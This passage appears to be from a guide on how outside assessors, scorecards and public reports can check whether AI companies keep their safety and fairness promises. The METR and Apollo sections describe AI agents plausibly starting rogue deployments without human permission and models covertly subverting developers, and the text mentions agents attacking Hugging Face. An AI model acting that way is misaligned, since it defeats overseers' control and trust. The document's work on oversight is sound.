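The paper is a proposal that covers four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It does not name discrimination in hiring as a category. An auditor can use its method to check a fairness commitment, but shouldn't assume that a company with a good frontier audit has also been checked for fairness.

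### A prototype tried on two real systems

Kim and colleagues built something that an assessor of an ordinary company could pick up and use. They prefer the word "assurance" to "audit" because they associate audits with looking backwards and assigning blame. They want assessors to visit at several points during development and to recommend improvements. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
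- interview questions for each of those people, to find out whether they did it
- a maturity matrix, which describes good practice at each stage and rates the system against it
- a template for the report, adapted from business accounting

The chart is a sensible place to start. In the invented team, it might show that nobody is responsible for checking the tool after a customer installs it. An assessor who went straight to interviews could easily miss this gap, because no one would have that job. The framework also covers users and affected communities, so an assessor could talk to rejected applicants as well as engineers.

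The researchers tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on another that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners. They report early evidence that the method is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation, and finds problems specific to a system. They also learned from the trials that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

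This evidence is encouraging but limited. The research team tested its own method, and the six practitioners judged how usable and effective it seemed to them. Two systems are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a serious problem. Kim and colleagues also rely on the widely accepted premise that a better process causes better results for the people affected, and do not try to show it. They say larger and longer studies are necessary.

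Their definition of "third party" covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee from another department, whom many buyers would not accept as an outsider.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, an outside assessor, examined unreleased models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

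METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to get worse within months. METR published these findings even though the companies probably didn't welcome them.

The publication terms made this possible. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its confidential details METR could disclose. But the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation. This time it sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made only minor changes in response to their comments.

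METR is unusually open about the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw for any reason before approving the use of its information, and METR would not mention it. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth took part, disliked its private report and left. Publishing the list of participants at the outset would fix this, though some companies might then refuse to take part.

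The companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR noted a removal only where it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

Withholding evidence from a report doesn't necessarily make its conclusion wrong, but it limits what readers can learn from it. In the invented example, an assessor might see all nine versions that first had a large gap, including the one that reviewers approved without the gap being fixed. If the company removes that case as confidential, the report may still accurately conclude that the team "usually" repairs such gaps. But a buyer can't find out what happened in the exceptional case, and might not even suspect that there was one. An assessor who cannot publish an example should at least state how many examples are missing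 and whether they made the assessor more or less confident in the company.

METR also depended on the companies' goodwill. It writes that its need for strong working relationships with them affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which removals to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a buyer would want to see. Access can evidently influence an assessor much as a fee can, because the company can refuse it next time.

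METR stands by its conclusions, and an assessor trying to please the companies would be unlikely to publish this list of compromises. METR recommends clearer rules on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Working inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a company and has access to internal material and staff. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of such assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see versions of models saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible.

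Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not reward it.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are good because evidence could contradict them. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. This rule is stronger than the one in METR's pilot, where some removals went unmentioned.

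METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have METR retest OpenAI's monitoring. The interpretability company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. Such work may well make models safer, but a buyer should not count it as an independent check on OpenAI. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour.

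This mostly concerns models. Someone who wants to know how people at OpenAI decide between safety and a launch date would learn more from talking to staff, but the terms for those conversations are stricter.

### When the company must confirm what its staff said

Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

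The rule is defensible. Employees make mistakes, repeat rumours about other teams and sometimes accidentally reveal trade secrets. Financial auditors don't base a finding on inquiry alone either. A formal attestation is also more useful than an informal remark because outsiders can hold the company to it later.

But an auditor who hears something from staff and finds no document to support it can still report both facts. Under Apollo's terms, the company decides what happens to a statement that has no other support. Evidence about values, especially about rejected ideas, often consists of such statements.

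In the invented example, three people recall that the support worker objected to marking down applicants with gaps in their employment history. No record of this exists, but the company would happily attest to it because it is flattering. An engineer also says that the team published release 17 over the engineer's objection, after testing it on only 60 older applicants. The results file would prove how many were tested, but perhaps nothing would prove the objection. If the company declined to attest to it, readers would get the first story in full but only a note that the company refused to attest to the second.

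An assessor working under this rule can show the imbalance by reporting how many favourable and unfavourable statements the company attests to. If a company attested to 12 of 12 favourable statements but 2 of 8 unfavourable ones, readers would know to treat the report's account of the company's culture with caution, even if they never learned what the other six unfavourable statements were.

The rules about who may talk to assessors also matter. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint would therefore have to become known to the company first. That would deter many people anywhere, and probably more at OpenAI, which had dismissed three safety researchers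 a few weeks earlier in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

### The promise of employee-level access

In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Many safety researchers told NPR that the November programme falls far short of this.

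Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee can come across an argument there and ask a colleague about it, but an assessor who has to request each document must already suspect that it exists.

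Messages between colleagues can be important evidence for an assessor. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack. The report drew on company emails, in which executives called for faster testing. An assessor with access to every model but no correspondence might never learn about that disagreement, although the way a company handles one reveals its priorities.

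OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the claims being assessed.

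Some of the restrictions are easy to defend, because a company's messages contain medical details, salary disputes and customers' secrets, and every extra account gives attackers another way in. These risks justify limiting what assessors may copy or publish, but they don't explain why an employee should need approval before talking. OpenAI could also let assessors choose a few decisions, such as every launch delayed this year, and read only the messages about them.

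Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to let in four credible organisations, but argues that it does not keep Altman's promise. Judging by the published terms, he seems to be right. Altman's promise was also poorly worded, because employees' access varies so much. An engineer on the invented team can read all the code but not the managing director's email, and a receptionist can read neither. A pledge that named the systems, the people and the length of stay would have been much easier to check.

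The outside evaluation that the pledge concerns is still useful. NPR notes that outside evaluators have already revealed information about these companies, including in a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. That report prompted new calls for regulation.

The main differences between these arrangements come down to their terms:

| | Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | METR's pilot | Apollo at OpenAI |
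|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor sees | Documents, sampled records and staff, within a scope the company chose | Internal models and confidential information about how four companies use and monitor AI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff |
| What determines the questions | The standard and the company's own objectives | METR's assessment of rogue deployments | Four claims about subversion, set out in advance |
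| What the company provides | A fee and access | Access, which it could withdraw | Access, tools and computing power |
| Who controls publication | The company decides who reads the audit report | METR wrote the report, but companies approved confidential details | Apollo publishes, OpenAI can request removals, and staff remarks need attestation or proof |

An auditor of the invented team could borrow from all three. Certification has regular visits and a standard that anyone can read. METR's pilot gave companies no veto over the public report, and Apollo can explain how each removal affected its conclusions.

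### The White House accord

Outside assessment of the largest American developers may soon become routine. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text is two pages long and calls for four layers of oversight:

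1. internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether people fix the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that repairs happen

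This structure is sound, particularly because the external auditor's findings go to directors as well as to the managers who run the controls. In the invented company, such a committee could have learned about the version released with a large gap even if the head of product had not mentioned it.

The accord is voluntary, though. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes it as allowing that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The officials who oversee it, the Super Intelligence Force, have no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company that misses a deadline will mainly face embarrassment.

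The accord originally had no deadlines at all. The task force and the six companies have since agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By the end of | Each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engaged an outside auditor, and announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
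| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls, and tried to convene an independent committee of directors to check whether it is keeping its promises |

The accord's dates make it easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But a company could hire an auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, so the two may have to agree on a contract without knowing what the work involves. The last item commits a company only to "aim" for a meeting. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline even if it hired an auditor on 30 December and got its first report in 2029.

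The accord is also about the dangers of advanced models, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that all the controls it calls for work and still not know whether a company treats job applicants fairly.

### What "independent" would have to mean

The accord requires an independent auditor but does not define independence. Desai points out that it also does not say who is qualified or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging. Another might agree on a narrow scope that excludes the main risks, then present a favourable report as an endorsement of everything it does.

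Desai's criticism is right, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter qualifications. OpenAI, for example, presents its embedded assessments as a way of living up to the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and without a definition the claim would be hard to disprove, whatever restrictions the assessors had accepted.

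Money is the most obvious threat to independence, because an assessor paid by the client usually hopes for more work next year. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to submit to an independent review of their own work. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing a waiting period for people who move between assessors and the companies they assess, and an urgent search for other ways to pay assessors. They also want a body like the PCAOB that could take away an auditor's accreditation, a power the Super Intelligence Force does not have.

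It is hard to find someone other than the company to pay the assessor. Twenty customers of the invented company could each contribute £1,500 and choose an assessor together, so the assessor would not need to please the head of product. But customers want good candidates quickly, and may not much mind if the tool overlooks some qualified people. Applicants have the strongest interest in the findings, but they have no practical way to pay for an assessment.

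An assessor can also have a financial interest without receiving a fee. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that might want to sell itself to OpenAI later would have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a rule that covered only fees would not address that.

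Companies can also shop for a favourable opinion by quietly hiring several assessors and publishing only the best report. If a company's practices are borderline, each competent assessor might have a 30% chance of giving it a good report. With three assessors who judge independently, the chance of at least one good report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even if all three are honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to prevent this. Requiring companies to disclose every assessment they start, including those they end early, would also help.

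For a small company, most of this can go into the contract. The invented team's customers might ask for terms like these:

The assessor chooses the questions, the releases to examine and the people to interview. Any employee may speak to the assessor privately, without telling the company. The company has 14 days to correct factual errors and to ask for the removal of personal data or trade secrets, but it may not remove a finding. In the report, the assessor states how much material was removed at the company's request and whether it would have made the company look better or worse. If either side ends the work early, the assessor may announce this. The assessor has sold the company nothing else in the past two years and will sell it nothing else for the next two.

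The company may have a good reason to refuse one of these terms. For example, a customer's contract might forbid it to share applicants' personal data. The assessor could then work with records that leave out the names. If the company refuses to let employees talk privately with the assessor, the assessor should ask for the reason in writing and print it at the front of the report.

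## Judging from outside with public reports and scorecards

Most people cannot choose an assessor or negotiate access to a company's files. An applicant rejected by the invented team's tool, or a buyer who has to compare ten vendors in a week, has only what companies publish and what others have concluded from it. Published documents mainly show what a company is willing to say about itself, but a careful reader can still learn something about how its staff make decisions, mostly from the numbers, the admitted failures and the changes in wording.

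### Reading a company's own report

Microsoft and Google each publish an annual report on responsible AI. Much of the text describes policies and procedures, which is evidence of how each company's process is designed. Counts of cases come closer to showing whether the company follows that process, but readers also need to know the total each count is out of and what happened in those cases.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that one of the company's red teams, which attack its own systems to find faults, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The count shows that the team is active, but to judge whether its work protects anyone, a reader would also need to know how many products launched without an exercise, how many exercises found a serious fault, and whether any exercise delayed a launch. Microsoft's count of sensitive-use reviews has the same weakness.

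A case study in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) is too vague to show how often an image generator called MAI-Image-2 produces harmful pictures. Staff looked at more than 2,000 of its pictures and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. That could mean two pictures, or about one in 1,000, but it could also mean 20, or about one in 100. The difference is large for a product with millions of users.

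Elsewhere Microsoft gives the total needed to calculate a rate. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 of them, or about one in 18, became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as harm caused by AI and 28% as not a vulnerability. If those are percentages of the 600, roughly 80 cases involved harm. It will be worth comparing next year's figure with this one, although a rise could simply mean that more people reported problems.

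Readers should also look for cases that went badly. Microsoft describes one in which outside researchers found that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had harmed a customer this way, and fixed the fault. The case usefully shows that an audit log can be incomplete. But the researchers could have disclosed the fault themselves, so Microsoft's admission is weaker evidence of candour than one about a fault that only its staff knew of.

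The company also picks its own case studies. Microsoft's accounts of the image generator, an office agent and a health assistant all end in a release. One of them does describe a trade-off, in which the team working on the earlier version of the image generator made a filter for pictures of children stricter, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures. An account of a product that Microsoft decided not to release would be better evidence.

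The last check is to compare the report with its previous edition. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) grouped its methods under the four headings of a framework from NIST, the US standards agency: govern, map, measure and manage. The 2026 edition uses seven headings of Google's own. The change probably wasn't meant to hide anything, but it makes a discontinued practice harder to spot.

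The invented team could publish a useful report on a single page:

| Subject | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | "We completed 40 fairness reviews." | "We published 40 releases. Nine first showed a large gap, and we repaired eight of them before release." |
| Failures | "We take every incident seriously." | "We published one version with a large gap. These were the reviewers' reasons, and this is who approved it." |
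| Changes | "We have strengthened our commitments." | "From January we compare qualified applicants. One of last year's versions would have failed the new test." |

A dishonest team could invent the better versions too, but a former employee or a customer with the test results could contradict them.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Few readers have time to compare many companies' reports, so researchers publish scorecards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated pictures.

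The eight commitments were worded too loosely to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. For each company and indicator, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and scored the company 1 if the evidence was sufficient and 0 if it was not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations using the same documents. They agreed on 363, or 76%, which is respectable but still leaves disagreement on nearly one in four. The whole group discussed those cases.

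The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and pictures, with an average of 92%, but eight of the 16 don't make models that generate either, and many got the points for that reason. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. Palantir, a data analysis company, accounts for the whole difference. The text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, but the table of individual scores gives it full marks. Readers who plan to rely on one company's score should check the individual entries and the evidence for them, which Wang and colleagues have published.

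A zero on this scorecard means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has a decent reason not to publish how it guards its model weights. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies had a programme for detecting theft by their own staff, but only 3 of those 12 had said so publicly. The average on that indicator would be 3 out of 16, or 19%, although 75% of the companies were keeping their promise.

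A score of 1 can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations. Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in writing to its romantic chatbots, but this could not affect the score because the objection was not yet public and the researchers used only what companies had chosen to release. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company was doing something that contradicted it. They gave Meta the point while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

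The scorecard is therefore a fairly good measure of how well companies document their promises in public, but a much weaker measure of whether they keep them. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as sufficient evidence and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it, though they do not accept everything on the page as sufficient.

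### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the public-radio programme *Here & Now* covered a study of AI companies weakening their safety promises. The study was the latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme dangers. The institute's staff collected public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual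 ones confidential.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. This is the most solid finding in the index, because anyone can check it by comparing the old text with the new one. The same is true of the finding that all four companies used to ban military uses of their AI and have gradually reversed course. In the foreword to its 2026 report, Google says only that it updated its principles to reflect its "latest understanding" of opportunities and risks.

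The grades are harder to interpret. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more evidence, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. This was the first edition of the index in which xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The fall may reflect worse practice, less information or both. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document.

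Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still be careful, so the indicator partly measures agreement with a campaign. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel with more varied views might have graded more generously, though that doesn't make these grades wrong.

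Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about controls, since a company can't monitor a model running on someone else's computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral could not follow the Future of Life Institute's recommendation to publish a full account of how it assesses risks before release. The fullest reply on the weakened promises is the explanation Anthropic had already given in February.

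A buyer of hiring software would learn little from any of these grades, because the index gives most weight to the largest dangers of the most capable models.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's scaling policy originally used "if-then" rules, which required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

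Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not stepping in as it had hoped.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

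Anthropic added that it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to always comply, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly "before we reach these higher levels".

The third reason is an odd defence of dropping the pause, because a company that cannot build the safeguards can still stop training, and the commitment was meant for that situation. The stronger argument is that if Anthropic paused alone, the most capable models might come from less careful companies. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". That risk may be real, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

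*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. An auditor should judge each decision by the wording in force on its date, and by that rule the policy change alone is not a breach. To show a breach, someone would have to find a model that Anthropic kept training before 24 February without the required safeguards. The company says that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a level, it applied the stricter safeguards.

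But if a company never had to keep a promise, the promise is no evidence that the company would have kept it. Anthropic introduced one demanding set of safeguards in May 2025, in its own words "at reasonable costs", and withdrew a commitment that it expected to cost much more. The withdrawal is better evidence than the original promise of what the company will do when another commitment becomes expensive.

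The February change was one of the charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement also accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. Six days after publication, the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible.

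The signatories disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement on this text is mildly impressive. But their thousand signatures shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because most signatories presumably know only what the press and the company have published. Some also run other AI companies. The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair as a description of the February change, which the company announced and explained in a long post the same day. It better describes the earlier disappearance of the "warning sign evaluations".

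One signatory was Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that had ranked Anthropic first in July. The two judgements are compatible, because a C+ can be the highest grade given and still be a poor one. This is easy to forget when a company advertises that it came first.

Constantin reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. Whether or not the accusation is fair, comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells the public is a good method. A company that sells shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so it may describe its plans more frankly in its prospectus than on its page of principles.

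In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders can easily check some of the goals, such as publishing a set of policy proposals, but not others, such as keeping central records of all its important development work. Saving a dated copy of the goals would help anyone who wants to hold the company to them, because Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July.

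### When a law requires publication

A company's silence would be easier to interpret if companies had to publish. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race and sex every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. A New York customer of the invented team might have to comply.

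For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. About 95% of the employers had no audit report that the students could find, but those employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no automated tool has nothing to post. The law also applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose recruiters read the tool's top 50 applications and then choose freely could argue that it doesn't. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies.

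It is unclear how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. If 40 did, the 18 reports would mean that 45% of them complied, compared with 9% if 200 did.

The audits that employers did post may also make the tools look fairer overall than they are. Nearly all of them reported ratios between groups above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths test. The tools may be that fair, but it is also possible that employers with bad results stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it, in which case nobody would see their audits.

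In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two, but so few complaints are weak evidence that companies were complying. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the right office, and applicants can't easily complain about a tool that nobody has told them about.

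The auditors called their 17 cases "potential" for much the same reason that Wright and colleagues would not count missing notices as violations. Proving a violation requires knowing how each employer uses its tool, and that information is held inside the company.

A small change to the law would let outsiders learn something when an employer posts nothing. The city could require every employer above a certain size to post a statement each year, even if it only says "We use no automated hiring tools" or "We use one, but it is outside the law because our recruiters make the decision". A missing statement would then be a violation, and a false one would give a regulator or a former recruiter a specific claim to disprove. Even without such a law, buyers can put the question to every vendor on their list and record which ones decline to answer.

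## Weighing the evidence and writing the finding

An auditor who has read the invented team's code, traced its records and interviewed its 12 members still has to decide what to conclude from the evidence. For every piece of evidence, the auditor can ask how much more likely it is if the team applies the value than if the team only claims to.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgement

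If 60 of 100 teams that apply their fairness principle could show logs of releases they changed, but only 15 of 100 teams that just talk about it could, then a team that applies the principle is four times as likely to be able to show such logs. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely from either kind of team and shouldn't change anyone's mind, while evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the team.

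Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, apply the idea to political history, where researchers also have to explain single cases from documents and interviews. They advise researchers to imagine that one explanation is true, ask how surprising the evidence would be, and then do the same for the rival explanation. A published policy would be unsurprising even if the invented team cared nothing for applicants, because somebody can write one in an afternoon and customers like to see it. Evidence that is easy to produce therefore usually has a ratio close to 1.

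A late release is stronger evidence than a £20,000 certificate that every large customer demands, because a team that doesn't care about applicants has little reason to accept the delay. Expense alone doesn't make evidence strong, since careless teams would buy the certificate too.

Fairfield and Charman also recommend including the source when describing testimony. The evidence is that the head of product said the team delayed a release for the applicants' sake, not that the team did so. A head of product whose bonus depends on the audit might say this whether or not it is true.

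### The invented team, starting from even odds

Suppose the auditor has only a week and gathers four pieces of evidence. The auditor starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the team applies its principle. *Bayesian Reasoning for Qualitative Replication Analysis* gives the rule for what to do next, which is to multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. The numbers of teams below are assumptions:

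| Evidence | Teams that apply the value, out of 100, that would have it | Teams that only say so, out of 100, that would have it | Ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published policy | 99 | 90 | 1.1 | 52% |
| A fairness test in the code | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Logs of two changed releases | 60 | 15 | 4 | 87% |
| Detailed, matching interviews with people the auditor chose | 60 | 20 | 3 | 95% |

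The four ratios multiply to about 20, so the odds are 20 to 1, or 95%.

If someone wrote the logs months after the releases and the head of product chose the interviewees, the auditor might lower each of those ratios to 1.2, because a team that only claims to apply its values could easily arrange both. The product then falls to about 2.4, or a probability of 70%. A summary could describe the evidence in both cases as a policy, a test, two logs and some interviews.

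The calculation should also include evidence against the team. If the auditor learns that the reviewers approved a version with a large gap, and judges this 0.3 times as likely from a team that applies the value as from one that doesn't, the 95% drops to 86%.

### What the numbers can bear

The ratios are judgements, since nobody has counted 200 teams, and Fairfield and Charman warn that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They still think the numbers are useful for locating disagreements. If one board member reaches 95% and another 86%, they can compare ratios, find that they differ only about the logs, and ask when the logs were written.

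The starting odds are also a choice. Even odds avoid favouring either side, but a board member who has seen many empty promises might start at 20%. Fairfield and Charman suggest trying several starting points:

| Starting probability | Logs from the time, interviewees chosen by the auditor | Logs written later, interviewees chosen by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% |
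| 80% | 99% | 90% |

After seeing the better evidence, all three readers think the team probably applies its principle. The worse evidence leaves their earlier views mostly unchanged.

Even 95% falls well short of what Fairfield and Charman consider decisive. They measure evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying. The policy and the test together come to about 2 decibels, and people barely notice a change of 3 decibels in volume. All four pieces together come to 13 decibels. For evidence that decisively favours one explanation over another, they suggest about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1.

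Multiplying the ratios also overstates the evidence when sources depend on each other. Someone who faked the logs has probably also told colleagues what to say. So if the team only claims to apply its values, and the auditor has already seen convincing logs, matching interviews would not be very surprising. The ratio for the interviews might then be 1.2 instead of 3, which would lower the total odds to about 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The remedy is triangulation, which means checking a claim against sources that could not easily be wrong in the same way. A customer's email about the delay would add more than an interview with a fourth engineer who had read the same log.

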